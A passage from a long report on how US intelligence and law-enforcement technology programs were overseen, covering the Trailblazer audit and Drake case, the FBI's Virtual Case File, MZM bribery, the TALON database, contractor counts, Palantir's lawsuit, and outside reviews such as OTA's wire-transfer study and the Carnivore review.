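Hayden's third reason was legal. He wrote that the NSA's lawyers had told ThinThread's advocates that no system could legally do what theirs did with data about Americans. To find foreigners' contacts, ThinThread had to collect records of who communicated with whom, including many involving people in the United States. Its advocates answered that it encrypted those records and discarded everything irrelevant. But the lawyers were concerned about the collection itself, and encrypting the records afterwards would not fix that. Binney and Wiebe thought the harm came from storing everything and letting analysts read it. Eddington says that what the NSA's lawyers told the auditors flatly contradicts Hayden's memoir.

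He and the ThinThread team also believe that the system could have prevented the September 11 attacks, a much bigger claim than the auditors made. Drake has said that a later test on an NSA database found the plot. Nobody has published that test, and a search run after the attacks has the advantage of hindsight, as Hank Asher's list of suspects showed.

The NSA could have avoided much of this dispute by running ThinThread at more sites while it built Trailblazer. Congress had asked for roughly that. Eddington (2020), in *State sanctioned secrecy*, wrote that Roark had put language in the fiscal year 2002 intelligence authorization bill directing wider deployment, and that Hayden refused. Hayden complained that his technicians had gone outside the chain of command to lobby Roark, a congressional aide, against decisions they had opposed internally without success. That is an understandable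 reaction from a general, but Roark was asking how an agency her committee oversaw was spending its money.

### The end of Trailblazer

Before the auditors finished, Congress used the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2004 to move the power to approve the NSA's major modernization purchases from the agency to the Pentagon's acquisition chief. An official outside the NSA could therefore read the audit and act on it.

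The auditors also recommended that an independent team assess Trailblazer before Milestone B, when the Pentagon decides whether to move a program from demonstration to full development, and give the results to whoever made that decision. Milestone B was due in December 2004, the month of their report. Technical problems delayed it to February 2005. An advisory panel set up by the NSA's director then recommended new cost and schedule plans, which delayed it again, to late summer. In February the NSA told the auditors that the delay left time for the assessment, and that it expected the team's report by the end of May.

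The NSA's own inspector general, Joel Brenner, had also come to think that audits were done too late. In *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco*, he recalls telling his audit chief, "We were writing the histories of ancient train wrecks." His office's reports had led to no canceled contracts, savings or demotions. He ordered the office to audit contracts while they were still active and to report 60 days before each milestone decision.

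In September 2004, Brenner's office had reported excessive labor rates and cost increases that lacked a proper basis on a Trailblazer support contract. The emptywheel post concludes that SAIC was overcharging, but the contract was for engineering and technical assistance, and the released audit does not name the contractor.

The NSA eventually abandoned Trailblazer. Eddington's lawsuit later forced the agency to disclose that it had spent at least $696 million on the program between October 2001 and September 2005. He says the money produced one failed prototype. In 2017, before he had that figure, he estimated the cost at close to $1 billion. The full total is still secret. The auditors were right about Trailblazer, but they took 27 months from the complaint to report their findings officially, and the NSA spent most of the known sum before or during the audit.

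### The raids and the prosecution

The audit's second page carried a notice about the hotline the complainants had used, with the promise that "the identity of each writer and caller is fully protected."

The press reported on Trailblazer and ThinThread, notably *The Baltimore Sun* in 2006. Wiebe says the complainants had discussed going to reporters, which they called the nuclear option. Drake did it without telling the others. In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis, Roark and Drake while investigating a different leak, the disclosure of the warrantless surveillance to *The New York Times*.

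Prosecutors charged only Drake. The 2010 indictment accused him of keeping national defense information without authorization, and Government Executive's *A Whistleblowing Precedent* reports that he faced up to 35 years in prison. POGO reported that most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents related to his help with the audit. So the government prosecuted him largely for keeping papers about a complaint that its own inspector general had upheld in important respects.

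The case collapsed in June 2011, days before trial. An advocate for whistleblowers, writing on Daily Kos, attributed the collapse to adverse rulings by the judge and hostile press coverage. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for exceeding authorized use of a government computer. He had lost his career in government and went to work in an Apple store.

John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, later alleged that officials in the inspector general's office had revealed Drake's identity to criminal investigators and destroyed documents that might have helped his defense. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints, concluded in March 2016 that officials might have destroyed such evidence, and it was still looking into both men's cases in late 2017. Eddington made broader accusations against the inspector general's office in Just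 Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation*.

*Why is Mattis Declaring War on Whistleblowers?* (Eddington, 2017) reports that in May 2016 a panel of inspectors general from other agencies found that George Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general, had retaliated against a whistleblower. The case was unrelated to Trailblazer, but it gave NSA employees another reason to doubt that they could complain safely.

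The auditors appear to have kept their promise of confidentiality in the report, which names none of the people who feared reprisal. But they had no power over the FBI or the Justice Department, and an employee who gives documents to an auditor has usually handled classified material in ways a prosecutor can call a crime.

### Getting the audit released

POGO obtained the audit under the Freedom of Information Act in June 2011, about two weeks after Drake's plea. Censors had removed about 100 paragraphs, 80 of which the government had marked unclassified, by Eddington's count. The inspector general released a similarly censored version to another requester in 2016 and justified the cuts by citing national security, the NSA's special secrecy law and the exemption for internal deliberations.

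That secrecy law, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, lets the agency withhold almost anything about its activities, even if the information is unclassified. Eddington requested the full audit in March 2015 and sued in January 2017. In July 2017 the Pentagon gave him a version with fewer redactions, which he used for most of his case against Hayden's memoir. The NSA released the $696 million figure when it faced a public trial. The judge declined to appoint an expert with a security clearance to review about 800 pages that remained secret, and Eddington settled in September 2020.

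He reasonably concluded that an agency should not be able to stop the public from reading an audit of itself. Some of the cuts may have protected real intelligence methods, but it is hard to see how withholding the total spent on a canceled program did.

The inspector general sent the audit to the intelligence, armed services and defense appropriations panels of both houses of Congress in 2004. Members with the right clearances could read it seven years before the public could, but they could not discuss it openly. In 2006, while the audit was still secret, the Senate confirmed Hayden as CIA director by 78 votes to 15.

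### Able Danger

Insiders are not always right. Anthony Shaffer, an Army Reserve officer who had worked with the Able Danger project, and Scott Phillpott, the Navy captain who had run it, were the best-known people to claim that it had identified Mohammed Atta before September 11. Like ThinThread's builders, they said the government had ignored a warning system that worked.

The same inspector general's office that had agreed with much of the Trailblazer complaint rejected their claim in 2006. Its investigators thought most of the witnesses were remembering a single chart, which showed the al-Qaeda cells behind earlier attacks. They also rejected Shaffer's complaint that the Defense Intelligence Agency had revoked his security clearance to punish him for speaking out.

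The two inquiries differed mainly in what the inspectors could check. The Trailblazer auditors had contracts, budgets, several technical reviews and a working prototype, and most of their questions concerned a program still under way. The Able Danger investigators had to decide whether a face had appeared on a chart six years earlier, and witnesses remembered it differently. The Army had deleted the project's data in 2000 because of its rules on keeping information about Americans. The deletion protected the privacy of people in the files, but without the data Shaffer and Phillpott could not prove their story, nor could the inspector general conclusively disprove it.

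## How agencies supervised the companies they hired

Auditors usually arrived after an agency had spent the money. The officials who managed a contract could act sooner, because they approved the company's plans, tested its product and paid its bills. This supervision failed in an FBI program, where the bureau could not decide what it wanted SAIC to build, and in a Pentagon program, where officials took jobs and favors from a company whose work they were reviewing.

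### How supervision was supposed to work

Suppose an agency wants software that lets its analysts search old case reports. Its staff write requirements for it, such as answering within three seconds and hiding informants' names from anyone without permission to see them. A contracting officer chooses a type of contract, picks a company and signs. A program manager follows the work day to day. When the company delivers the software, the agency tests it against the requirements, then accepts or rejects it.

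The type of contract determines who pays when a project goes over budget. Under a fixed-price contract for $10 million, a company that spends $14 million loses $4 million. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the $14 million and usually adds a fee. Companies are reluctant to promise a fixed price for something nobody has built before, so agencies often used cost reimbursement for custom software. The government then bears most of the risk, so it has to watch the work closely.

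Everything depends on the requirements. Testers have no grounds for rejecting a product because it lacks a feature that nobody asked for.

### Virtual Case File

In 2001 FBI agents still kept their case files on paper, and they had to go through 12 screens to upload one document to the computer system that backed up the files. That June the FBI hired SAIC, which later led the Trailblazer team, to improve its investigative software as part of a larger modernization called Trilogy. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) describes what followed.

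SAIC was at first supposed to put a web interface on the old system. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI decided the old system was not worth saving and told SAIC to build a replacement, Virtual Case File, in which agents would write, approve and search their files electronically.

To move quickly, the FBI had bought through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, which kept a list of approved companies. An office there was the contracting office, so the people who administered the contract did not work for the FBI, which needed the software. The contract reimbursed SAIC's labor costs and allowed an extra fee for good performance. It set no firm deadlines, no points at which the FBI had to decide whether to continue, and no penalties for late delivery. SAIC had to make its best effort and could stop work if the FBI stopped paying.

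Explaining the early trouble at a hearing recorded in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Information Technology Modernization Program, Trilogy* (2005), FBI Director Robert Mueller said the FBI had no complete set of requirements until the summer of 2002, a year after it signed the contract. SAIC said the requirements then kept changing as agents looked at software, rejected it and asked for something else, and that each change disrupted other parts of the design. Senator Patrick Leahy counted 36 modifications to the contract.

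The FBI also kept changing its own managers. Between November 2001 and the audit, five people served as chief information officer or acting chief, and ten managed parts of Trilogy. The plan they inherited was to finish the system in 22 months and switch the whole FBI over to it at once. SAIC had eight teams working in parallel.

The FBI had trouble telling how the work was going. SAIC used a scheduling tool that the FBI's scheduler did not know, so he could not check whether the schedule's assumptions were reasonable, though the FBI later said it had been able to analyze the schedule. For more than two years, FBI staff with no experience of the job tried to make SAIC's software fit the computers and networks that another contractor was installing. At the end of 2003 the FBI hired a professional integrator, SAIC, to take over this work, so the company was coordinating a project that included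 its own late software. FBI inspectors also found that someone advising the bureau on funding for the Trilogy contracts worked for one of the contractors.

Mueller watched a demonstration in November 2003 and was impressed. SAIC delivered the first version a month later, and the FBI refused to accept it. FBI staff immediately found 17 deficiencies, then 59, and eventually 400. In January 2004 a group of outside engineers listed 37 basic design flaws. One was that a server's backup sat directly below it, so a spilled can of soda could have disabled both.

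Testing before acceptance therefore worked, but it came two and a half years after the FBI signed the contract. SAIC offered to finish the job for $56 million more and another year. Mueller instead ordered a much smaller version, which let agents approve documents electronically and send them to the old system. He also had the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on engineering, review the software SAIC had delivered in December 2003. Aerospace recommended discarding it and starting again with commercial products.

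The FBI ended Virtual Case File in March 2005. It had committed $170 million, about $51 million more than it first planned. Mueller put the loss at $104.5 million, after subtracting the value of reusable equipment and services and the money the FBI had not yet spent. According to American City & County's *FBI Pushed Ahead With Troubled Software*, a confidential report to the House Appropriations Committee concluded that the FBI had gone ahead with a $17 million pilot of the small version when it was already obvious that it would have to throw the software away.

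### The dispute over blame

SAIC defended itself at the hearing and in the trade press. The table shows its account alongside those of the FBI and the bureau's reviewers.

| Subject | FBI and its reviewers | SAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Firm by November 2002 | Not fixed until the middle of 2004 |
| Delivery in December 2003 | Unusable | An evaluation copy; some of the 17 "deficiencies" were new requests |
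| Quality of the software | Aerospace blamed a lack of engineering discipline | The code was uneven, but this did not compromise the system |
| Small version, December 2004 | A limited trial | Met every requirement, and the FBI should extend it |

Zalmai Azmi, the FBI's chief information officer, said the small version had only a tenth of the full system's capabilities. Arnold Punaro, an SAIC executive, rejected that figure and said Aerospace did not understand how complex the project was, according to Route Fifty's *Senators fume as FBI admits Trilogy foul-ups* (2005). Another SAIC official estimated that within a year the FBI could deploy most of what the company had designed and coded, according to Route Fifty's *SAIC says FBI should deploy its case management system* (2005).

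SAIC was right that the requirements kept changing, as the inspector general also found, and it fairly complained that Aerospace had reviewed only the older version. But Punaro weakened the company's defense by admitting in his written testimony that SAIC should have told Mueller the schedule was too ambitious, and that it had not adequately enforced common coding standards across its eight teams. SAIC was being paid for its hours, so it lost little by staying quiet about the schedule. Mueller accepted part of the blame on the FBI's behalf.

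Some FBI managers blamed the type of contract and thought the bureau should use only fixed-price ones. The consultants advising the FBI thought weak management had done more damage than the contract's terms. Computer Sciences Corporation, which was installing Trilogy's new computers and networks, had also worked without firm deadlines and run late. In January 2004 the FBI rewrote the terms so that the company would lose a fee of over $4 million and pay half the cost of any remaining work if it missed April 30. It finished in April. The penalties probably helped, although the FBI had also agreed to pay $22.9 million more in the same deal, and computers and cables are easier to specify than software.

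The reviewers also differed about requirements. The inspector general wanted the FBI to freeze them before it signed another contract. The National Research Council's *A Review of the FBI's Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Program* (2004) had favored prototypes and gradual deployment and said, in a passage that Punaro quoted, that even experienced developers cannot foresee every requirement. It had also warned that the modernization was "not currently on a path to success" and advised the FBI not to deploy Virtual Case File yet.

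An agency can follow both pieces of advice by freezing the requirements for one small piece at a time. The FBI did roughly this with the version it tested in New Orleans, which SAIC delivered on time. The bureau also built a system for distributing intelligence reports in six months for $350,000, by freezing the requirements first and adapting software it already had. Both were much simpler than the full case system.

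Congress relied on the FBI for information about the project, but the completion dates in the bureau's quarterly reports kept changing. In May 2004 Mueller told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FBI was on track to deliver parts of Virtual Case File that year. Leahy later complained that Mueller had given no hint that progress had stopped. With Secure Flight, by contrast, GAO had checked the TSA's claims before Congress let the system go into use. Leahy said that senators asked GAO to look into the FBI project only after they had failed to get straight answers, and that frequent staff changes at the bureau then hindered GAO's auditors.

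### MZM and the Counterintelligence Field Activity

The Pentagon set up the Counterintelligence Field Activity in February 2002 to coordinate its defenses against spies and terrorists. According to *The Pentagon's Counterspies* (Richelson, 2007), the agency had about 400 employees and 800 to 900 contractor staff. From March 2004 it awarded companies at least $33 million for ways to search documents, commercial data and internet traffic for terrorists and spies. Northrop Grumman, for example, worked on "Person Search," which was meant to gather information on a named person from government and commercial databases.

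One of the agency's contractors was MZM, a Washington company whose owner, Mitchell Wade, had worked at the Defense Department and knew officials there. He pleaded guilty in February 2006 to bribery and other crimes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense contractor Mitchell Wade pleads guilty to bribing former Congressman "Duke" Cunningham* (2006) describes how he got around each stage of the purchasing system.

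1. **Competition.** In September 2002 MZM obtained a blanket purchase agreement, a kind of charge account that let defense agencies order up to $225 million of work from it without asking for other bids.
2. **Orders.** Wade persuaded the Counterintelligence Field Activity and an Army intelligence center in Virginia to place orders. Defense officials gave him inside information that helped MZM tailor a proposal.
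3. **Performance reviews.** MZM needed good reviews to keep getting orders. Wade hired one defense official's son, at the government's expense, and offered a job to an official who oversaw much of MZM's work. He later hired that official too.
4. **Funding.** Wade paid more than $1 million in bribes to Representative Randy Cunningham, who sat on the House panel that controlled defense spending. He bought Cunningham's house at an inflated price and gave him the use of a yacht and a Rolls-Royce.

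One program manager recommended MZM, helped Wade shape his proposal and then rated the company's work. The first order that prosecutors tied to the manager's help was for only $194,000, according to Government Executive's *Contractor's bribery plea details efforts to influence Pentagon officials* (2006). MZM received more than $150 million in defense contracts from 2002 on.

Cunningham also sat on the House Intelligence Committee, where he could add earmarks (instructions to spend money on a particular project) to classified bills. Michael Stern, an outside investigator the committee hired, concluded that these favors had received almost no oversight, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Investigator* (2006) noted. Members of Congress outside the committee could not see the details. Cunningham steered $70 million to $80 million to the companies bribing him, according to Air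 & Space Forces Magazine.

Some committee staff became concerned, but Cunningham bullied them, UPI (2006) reported from a summary of Stern's findings. Stern wrote that the scheme had required "a lot of people to persuade, cajole, deceive, pressure, intimidate, bribe," according to CBS News. He told the Los Angeles Times for *Bribe scandal report says panel was used* that the committee had left the possible involvement of other members of Congress out of his assignment, so he did not examine it. His 59-page report was classified, but Jane Harman, the committee's senior Democrat, released a five-page summary in October 2006 over the chairman's objections.

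Congress had used its power over spending to shut down Total Information Awareness and to hold back CAPPS II. Cunningham used the same power to keep MZM in business, and the secrecy of the intelligence budget made this easier. Pentagon staff could have caught MZM by reviewing its work honestly, but Wade had corrupted some of the reviewers. Criminal investigators uncovered the scheme after newspapers questioned the sale of Cunningham's house, a sale recorded in public property records.

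### TALON

The Counterintelligence Field Activity also kept a database called Cornerstone for Threat and Local Observation Notices (TALONs), which were reports of suspicious activity near military sites. The Air Force had invented the format in 2001 for a kind of neighborhood watch, and the Pentagon extended it to all the services in May 2003. Reports could come from anyone and did not have to be verified before they entered the database.

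On December 13, 2005, NBC News revealed that the reports covered peaceful protesters. One report listed as a threat a handful of Floridians who had met at the Quakers' hall in Lake Worth to organize opposition to military recruiters in high schools. Another described a planned protest at an air show in Fort Lauderdale. A column beside that entry noted a "US group exercising constitutional rights," but the report stayed in the database.

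After two members of Congress asked for an investigation, the Department of Defense Inspector General concluded in *The Threat and Local Observation Notice (TALON) Report Program* (2007) that collecting the reports had been legal, because a Pentagon directive allowed the military to gather information on civilians to protect its people and property. But the directive also required the military to destroy such information within 90 days unless a law or an authorized exception let it keep the information longer, and the Counterintelligence Field Activity had not followed that rule.

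It could hardly have done so with its database, Cornerstone, which could not identify reports containing information about Americans or show which reports were due for review. Analysts could not edit or delete reports, and only the agency's computer staff could remove them. The directive dated from 1980, so whoever specified the database could have included the 90-day limit from the start.

The auditors reviewed 1,131 reports that the agency had deleted in the weeks around the NBC broadcast. Of these, 263 concerned protests and demonstrations, and 92 of the protest reports identified Americans by name or organization. Seventy-five described events that involved arrests, violence, property damage or other police matters, and the auditors cited these as proof that the reports were useful. They may have helped a base commander who expected a crowd at the gate, but they did little for the program's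 stated purpose of finding foreign terrorists. Because the auditors reviewed only deleted reports, their findings do not show what was in the rest of the database, which held about 13,000 reports in total.

The auditors could not tell whether the military's Northern Command, which kept its own set of TALONs, had broken the same rule, because it had deleted them all without keeping an archive. Investigators also had nothing left to check in the cases of Able Danger and the cargo pilot of ADVISE.

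The Pentagon closed the database in September 2007 and sent new threat reports to the FBI. A spokesman said the database's analytical value had declined and denied that the Pentagon closed it because of criticism. The under secretary for intelligence had been more candid that April, when he recommended ending the program and cited its image in Congress and the media. In August 2008 the Pentagon abolished the Counterintelligence Field Activity itself and moved its work to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

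### Counting the contractors

At the Counterintelligence Field Activity, contractors outnumbered government employees by two to one. Congress suspected that other intelligence agencies also depended on contractors, and complained that the agencies could not say how many they had or how much the contractors cost. In 2006 the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence began what became an annual count of "core" contractors, who work alongside government staff on tasks such as analysis, computing and program management. The count left out workers such as building guards. In August 2008 the office told reporters that core contractors made up about 27 percent of the intelligence workforce.

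The director's office told Congress that the number of core contractors at the eight civilian intelligence agencies and offices, which include the CIA and the FBI, fell by about 30 percent between 2009 and 2011. GAO tested the figures in *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014), the public version of a classified report, and could not confirm the drop. Part of it came from changes in the definition of a core contractor. One agency, for instance, had stopped counting its computer help desk.

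GAO's auditors compared 287 records with the contracts behind them:

- In about a fifth of the records, the reported cost was wrong by more than 10 percent.
- For 37 percent, the agencies lacked the documents to support the number of people reported.
- For 40 percent, nothing in the file supported the stated reason for using contractors, such as a need for rare expertise.

Agencies also counted contract workers in different ways. One reported 16 full-time workers on a contract, based on the hours the company had billed. Another agency's method, which used the hours estimated when the contract was signed, would have given 27 for the same contract. Some large agencies counted only contracts still active on September 30, so work that ended earlier in the year could be left out. GAO wanted to check the figures back to 2007, but some officials could not find their records.

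The auditors did not examine the nine military intelligence organizations, which include the NSA. Their sample was not random enough to generalize from, because the agencies had withheld sensitive contracts. Even so, errors were so common in the records they could see that Congress could not rely on the totals.

The count mattered because the law reserves some decisions for officials. A contractor may not set an agency's policy, for example, but may do work that shapes it. Suppose a contractor's employee tests two search tools for an agency and recommends one, and an official with no time to repeat the tests signs the recommendation. The official has formally made the decision, but has relied on the contractor's judgment to make it. Federal policy told agencies to watch this kind of work closely and to keep enough experts of their own to judge it.

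GAO found that only two of the departments involved, Homeland Security and State, had policies that generally covered these requirements. The yearly count was of no use here because it did not show which contractors were doing such work. The director's office generally agreed with GAO's recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee had raised similar concerns for years, including "[m]inimal controls over the use of contractor support."

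A shortage of in-house experts hurt the FBI's Virtual Case File project. The outside engineers who reviewed it in 2004 said that the bureau should have had enough engineering knowledge to act as an educated customer and direct the technical work. Instead, it had relied on describing what users wanted.

### Palantir and the move to licensed products

One response to failures like Virtual Case File was to buy commercial software instead of ordering custom systems. After September 11 the FBI had looked at existing products and decided none would do, but by 2005 Mueller thought suitable ones had appeared. Senator Barbara Mikulski told him that the government should buy off the shelf because its big technology projects had "always been a bust." DHS also replaced ADVISE with commercial software. In 2006 the FBI hired Lockheed Martin to build a new case system, Sentinel, largely from commercial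 products. That project also ran late, and the FBI took over the work before finishing it in 2012.

Palantir gained the most from this change. Its founders started it in 2003 to sell software that joined records from many sources and let an analyst follow the links between people, places and events. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, invested about $2 million. Access to CIA analysts, who tried early versions and told Palantir's engineers what to change, was more valuable than the money. Palantir paid for development mostly with investors' money and licensed the finished product to each customer.

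The Army preferred to build its own intelligence software. Several contractors were developing its main system, the Distributed Common Ground System, but many soldiers in Afghanistan found it slow and hard to use, and some units asked for Palantir instead. In 2012 a report by the Army's test command recommended sending more of Palantir's software to Afghanistan. The command then withdrew the report and issued another without the recommendation, and members of Congress demanded an explanation.

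When the Army planned the next version of the system, it again asked for a company to develop one, so Palantir could not offer its existing product. Palantir protested to GAO, which hears companies' complaints about government purchases, and sued after it lost. A 1994 law requires agencies to find out whether a commercial product could meet their needs before they pay for a new one. In October 2016 a federal judge ruled that the Army had not properly done so. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018, and the next year Palantir won an Army contract worth more than $800 million.

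The courts ruled only that the Army had to consider Palantir's software, not that the software was better. Still, the case made the Army accountable in a way that its own supervisors had not. Palantir had the money and the motive to sue and knew the product, advantages that a person wrongly listed in a TALON report lacked.

Agencies lost some power to inspect when they bought commercial products. When the government pays a company to write software, it usually gets broad rights to the code and can watch the work in progress, so the FBI could hand SAIC's software to Aerospace for review. A commercial vendor normally sells its standard license, without the source code. Under federal rules, agencies buying commercial products should rely mainly on the vendor's own quality checks instead of inspecting the work before delivery. Vendors also generally do not have to share their cost records to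 justify the price.

Agencies had often made poor use of these powers. The FBI could have inspected SAIC's design at any time, yet it did not learn of the 37 flaws until the software was late. A buyer can try a finished product before paying for it, and a few weeks of tests on real tasks may reveal more than years of progress reports. The agency still controls its own data, and it can require that the software delete old records and log every search, which would have helped with TALON.

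The loss was more serious for outside overseers. GAO found the flaw in how ADVISE matched people because DHS and the laboratories could explain how the tool worked. A licensed product's method for matching names may be a trade secret that the agency has never seen. Auditors would then have to test the software to learn how often it confuses two people, and they would need the vendor's permission or the agency's copy to do so.

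## Outside reviewers and how independent they were

Congress and the agencies sometimes asked outsiders to review these systems. The outsiders had skills the agencies lacked, and people who distrusted an agency might still believe the reviewers. How much the reviewers achieved depended on who chose them, what they could see, who controlled publication, and whether anyone acted on their findings.

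### The 1995 study of wire transfers

In the early 1990s, law enforcement, defense and intelligence agencies developed the idea of a computer system that would watch wire transfers for money laundering. MITRE, a nonprofit that does engineering work for the government, drafted several versions. Artificial intelligence software would compare every transfer with profiles of illegal ones and send the matches to investigators. In January 1994, a Senate subcommittee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office that worked for Congress, whether this was feasible.

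The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) consulted both sides for its report *Information Technologies for the Control of Money Laundering* (1995). Its workshops included the MITRE engineer who had written the proposals and a lawyer from the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Bankers, computer scientists, law professors and Treasury officials sat on its advisory panel. OTA took full responsibility for the report, so none of them had a veto.

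OTA's analysts first estimated how rare money-laundering transfers were. About 700,000 wire transfers a day passed through US systems, worth around $500 trillion a year. Criminals laundered perhaps $100 billion to $300 billion a year worldwide. If all that money crossed US systems once, in transfers of ordinary size, it would account for between 0.02 and 0.06 percent of transfers. OTA settled on 0.05 percent, or one transfer in 2,000, and called the estimate highly uncertain.

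The chapter *Technologies for Detecting Money Laundering* makes the same false positive calculation that Jonas and Harper applied to terrorists eleven years later. If software checks 40,000 transfers, 20 of them illegal, and classifies 95 percent correctly, it catches 19 of the illegal ones and also flags 1,999 legal ones. Software that was 99 percent accurate would still wrongly flag 400. At the full daily volume, the 95 percent version would flag about 35,000 legal transfers.

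Better profiles would have reduced the false positives, but OTA could not find a way to write them. Engineers usually build such profiles by interviewing experts or analyzing confirmed cases. There were no experts, because nobody screened large numbers of wire transfers for a living. Confirmed cases were scarce because investigations took years, and misleading because the police probably caught mainly the incompetent launderers. Software that learned from those cases would treat every undetected scheme as innocent.

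The transfers also contained little information. They averaged about 300 characters, and some foreign banks identified the sender only as "our good customer." One proposed warning sign was a round sum, such as $5 million, but bankers told OTA that most foreign exchange trades were in round amounts.

OTA called the automated system "fatally flawed" in its *Conclusions and Policy Options*. It also rejected a version for bank examiners, but it thought two narrower designs worth testing. In one, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, could demand the records of a person it already had documented reasons to suspect. In the other, which OTA considered to have severe privacy problems, banks would exclude transfers by well-known customers and send FinCEN the rest, about 150,000 a day. Both designs needed new laws, and OTA suggested special oversight to check that each stage worked before the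 next began. It printed FinCEN's comments next to its own conclusions.

The study came out in September 1995. Congress had already decided to stop funding OTA, which closed at the end of that month, so it could not examine Total Information Awareness or CAPPS II. Ted Senator, who ran FinCEN's artificial intelligence work and advised OTA, later managed a Total Information Awareness project, and David Jensen, an analyst on the study, did research for it.

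### Carnivore

Carnivore was a computer that FBI technicians connected to an internet provider's network, under a court order, to copy a suspect's traffic. It usually had no keyboard or monitor, and technicians controlled it over a telephone line. It examined every packet on that part of the network and recorded only those that matched its settings, so whoever entered the settings decided whose email the FBI got.

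After Congress and the press raised concerns, Attorney General Janet Reno ordered an independent technical review. The Department of Justice's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2000) gave bidders 13 days to respond and set strict terms:

- Reviewers had to answer four technical questions. Two assumed that agents used the system properly, and another asked whether its protections, including audit functions, matched the risks. If a legal question mattered, the department would supply the answer.
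- The department could reject individual reviewers whom it considered too inexperienced.
- The government would own the publication rights.
- The department would decide which passages to withhold, but it had to mark each cut and explain it.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of California at San Diego, Purdue, Michigan and Dartmouth did not bid to review Carnivore. *Questions nip at Carnivore* (Nextgov, 2000) quoted Jeffrey Schiller, MIT's network manager, as saying, "This is an attempt by the government to borrow our reputation." He told Fox News that the department could edit or even discard the report (*Scientists Refusing to Review FBI's 'Carnivore'*). A spokeswoman denied that the department would edit or censor anything. Schiller was broadly right about the powers the contract gave the department, whether or not it planned to use them.

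Dartmouth declined for a different reason. According to a press report reposted as *Universities Reject Opportunity To Screen*, an arm of the Justice Department had given the college $15 million to start a security institute, and a dean thought this created a conflict of interest.

The department hired IIT Research Institute, an affiliate of the Illinois Institute of Technology, which worked with the university's law school. Critics pointed to the reviewers' government ties, IT World Canada reported. But the reviewers had good access. They read the source code, interviewed the FBI's developers, installers and agents as well as internet providers, and ran 13 tests on a copy of Carnivore in their own laboratory. They also met three civil liberties groups and went beyond the department's questions. They examined everything Carnivore could do, including things the FBI did not intend, and the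 controls on the whole process, from the court order to data handling.

Smith, Perritt and colleagues (2000) found in *Independent Technical Review of the Carnivore System* that Carnivore collected what its settings told it to collect. But selecting one button could make it record all traffic of the most common type on that part of the network. Every operator logged in as "administrator," and the system kept no record of what each one did, so if an agent had widened the settings to read a neighbor's mail and then changed them back, the system could not have shown who did it. When a court order covered only the addresses on messages, Carnivore also recorded the messages' lengths, which may have exceeded the order.

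The reviewers did not run an automated check for hidden code, reasoning that the FBI had little incentive to hide anything when the advertised functions already allowed plenty of unauthorized surveillance. They recommended individual accounts, a log of every action, and saving the settings with each file of collected data. They also recommended that the FBI work toward publishing the source code and fix the weaknesses that suspects could exploit.

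The public had until December 1 to comment on the draft, and the final report followed a week later. It added advice to keep central control of Carnivore and have it document all its activities, but changed little else, according to Sullivan (2001). Representative Dick Armey, a Republican critic of the system, called it "a superficial review." The department had also asked five computer scientists what a proper review should cover. Their *Comments on the Carnivore System Technical Review* (Neumann, Spafford and three colleagues, 2000) argued that the analysis was too limited to show that Carnivore was correct or safe. The criticism is fair, but the missing log was a serious fault that the FBI could fix.

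The FBI later dropped Carnivore and used commercial software instead.

### The In-Q-Tel panel

Congress ordered a review of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, in the intelligence authorization law for fiscal year 2000. The CIA chose the reviewer, Business Executives for National Security, a nonprofit group of business leaders. Thirty of its members conducted the review, many of them from venture capital firms and investment banks, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). By June 2001 In-Q-Tel had received about $81 million from the CIA, invested $30 million in some two dozen projects, and brought three products to the pilot stage.

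The chairman wrote that several panel members began as skeptics, but the panel concluded that the business model "makes sense." It mainly criticized the CIA for not clearly defining what technology it needed, which made In-Q-Tel's success hard to judge, and for having no clear plans to use the products. The panel advised continuing In-Q-Tel for three more years and not expanding it beyond the CIA yet, as Nextgov's *CIA's In-Q-Tel still proving its worth* (2001) and Route Fifty's *Study says CIA's In-Q-Tel is on right track, but needs fine-tuning* (2001) reported.

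These reviewers were well qualified to judge a venture fund, and they criticized the agency that had picked them. But Congress had asked about the fund's strategy, structure and legal foundation, and press accounts mention no discussion of what the software would do with personal data. The CIA received the report in June, and the public saw it in August, five weeks before the September 11 attacks. Gilman Louie, In-Q-Tel's chief executive, later said that the attacks ended the doubts inside the agency.

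### The Pentagon's advisory committee

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld appointed the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee in February 2003, while Congress was fighting over Total Information Awareness, which was later canceled. The committee's members called data mining "a vital tool in the fight against terrorism" but wanted rules for all data mining, not only for that program. According to ASIS's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004), they recommended that an agency head authorize data mining in writing and that the department appoint a senior privacy officer. They also wanted a panel of outside advisers to resolve privacy issues, according to Onley's *Pentagon Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee urges data mining framework* (2004).

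The committee finished its report in March 2004, almost six months after Congress had banned the program's funding. This timing weakens the Pentagon's claim to its inspector general that the committee's work helped make a privacy impact assessment unnecessary, because an assessment in 2002 could have changed the contracts.

The public got the report about two months later. beSpacific's *DOJ Advisory Cmte. Warns About Data Mining and Privacy* (2004) linked to a copy from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, because the committee's website did not have it yet. Rumsfeld praised the report, and a House committee held a hearing on it in August. Congress did not adopt the general rules, and its 2007 act required agencies only to report on their data mining.

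### The Secure Flight Working Group

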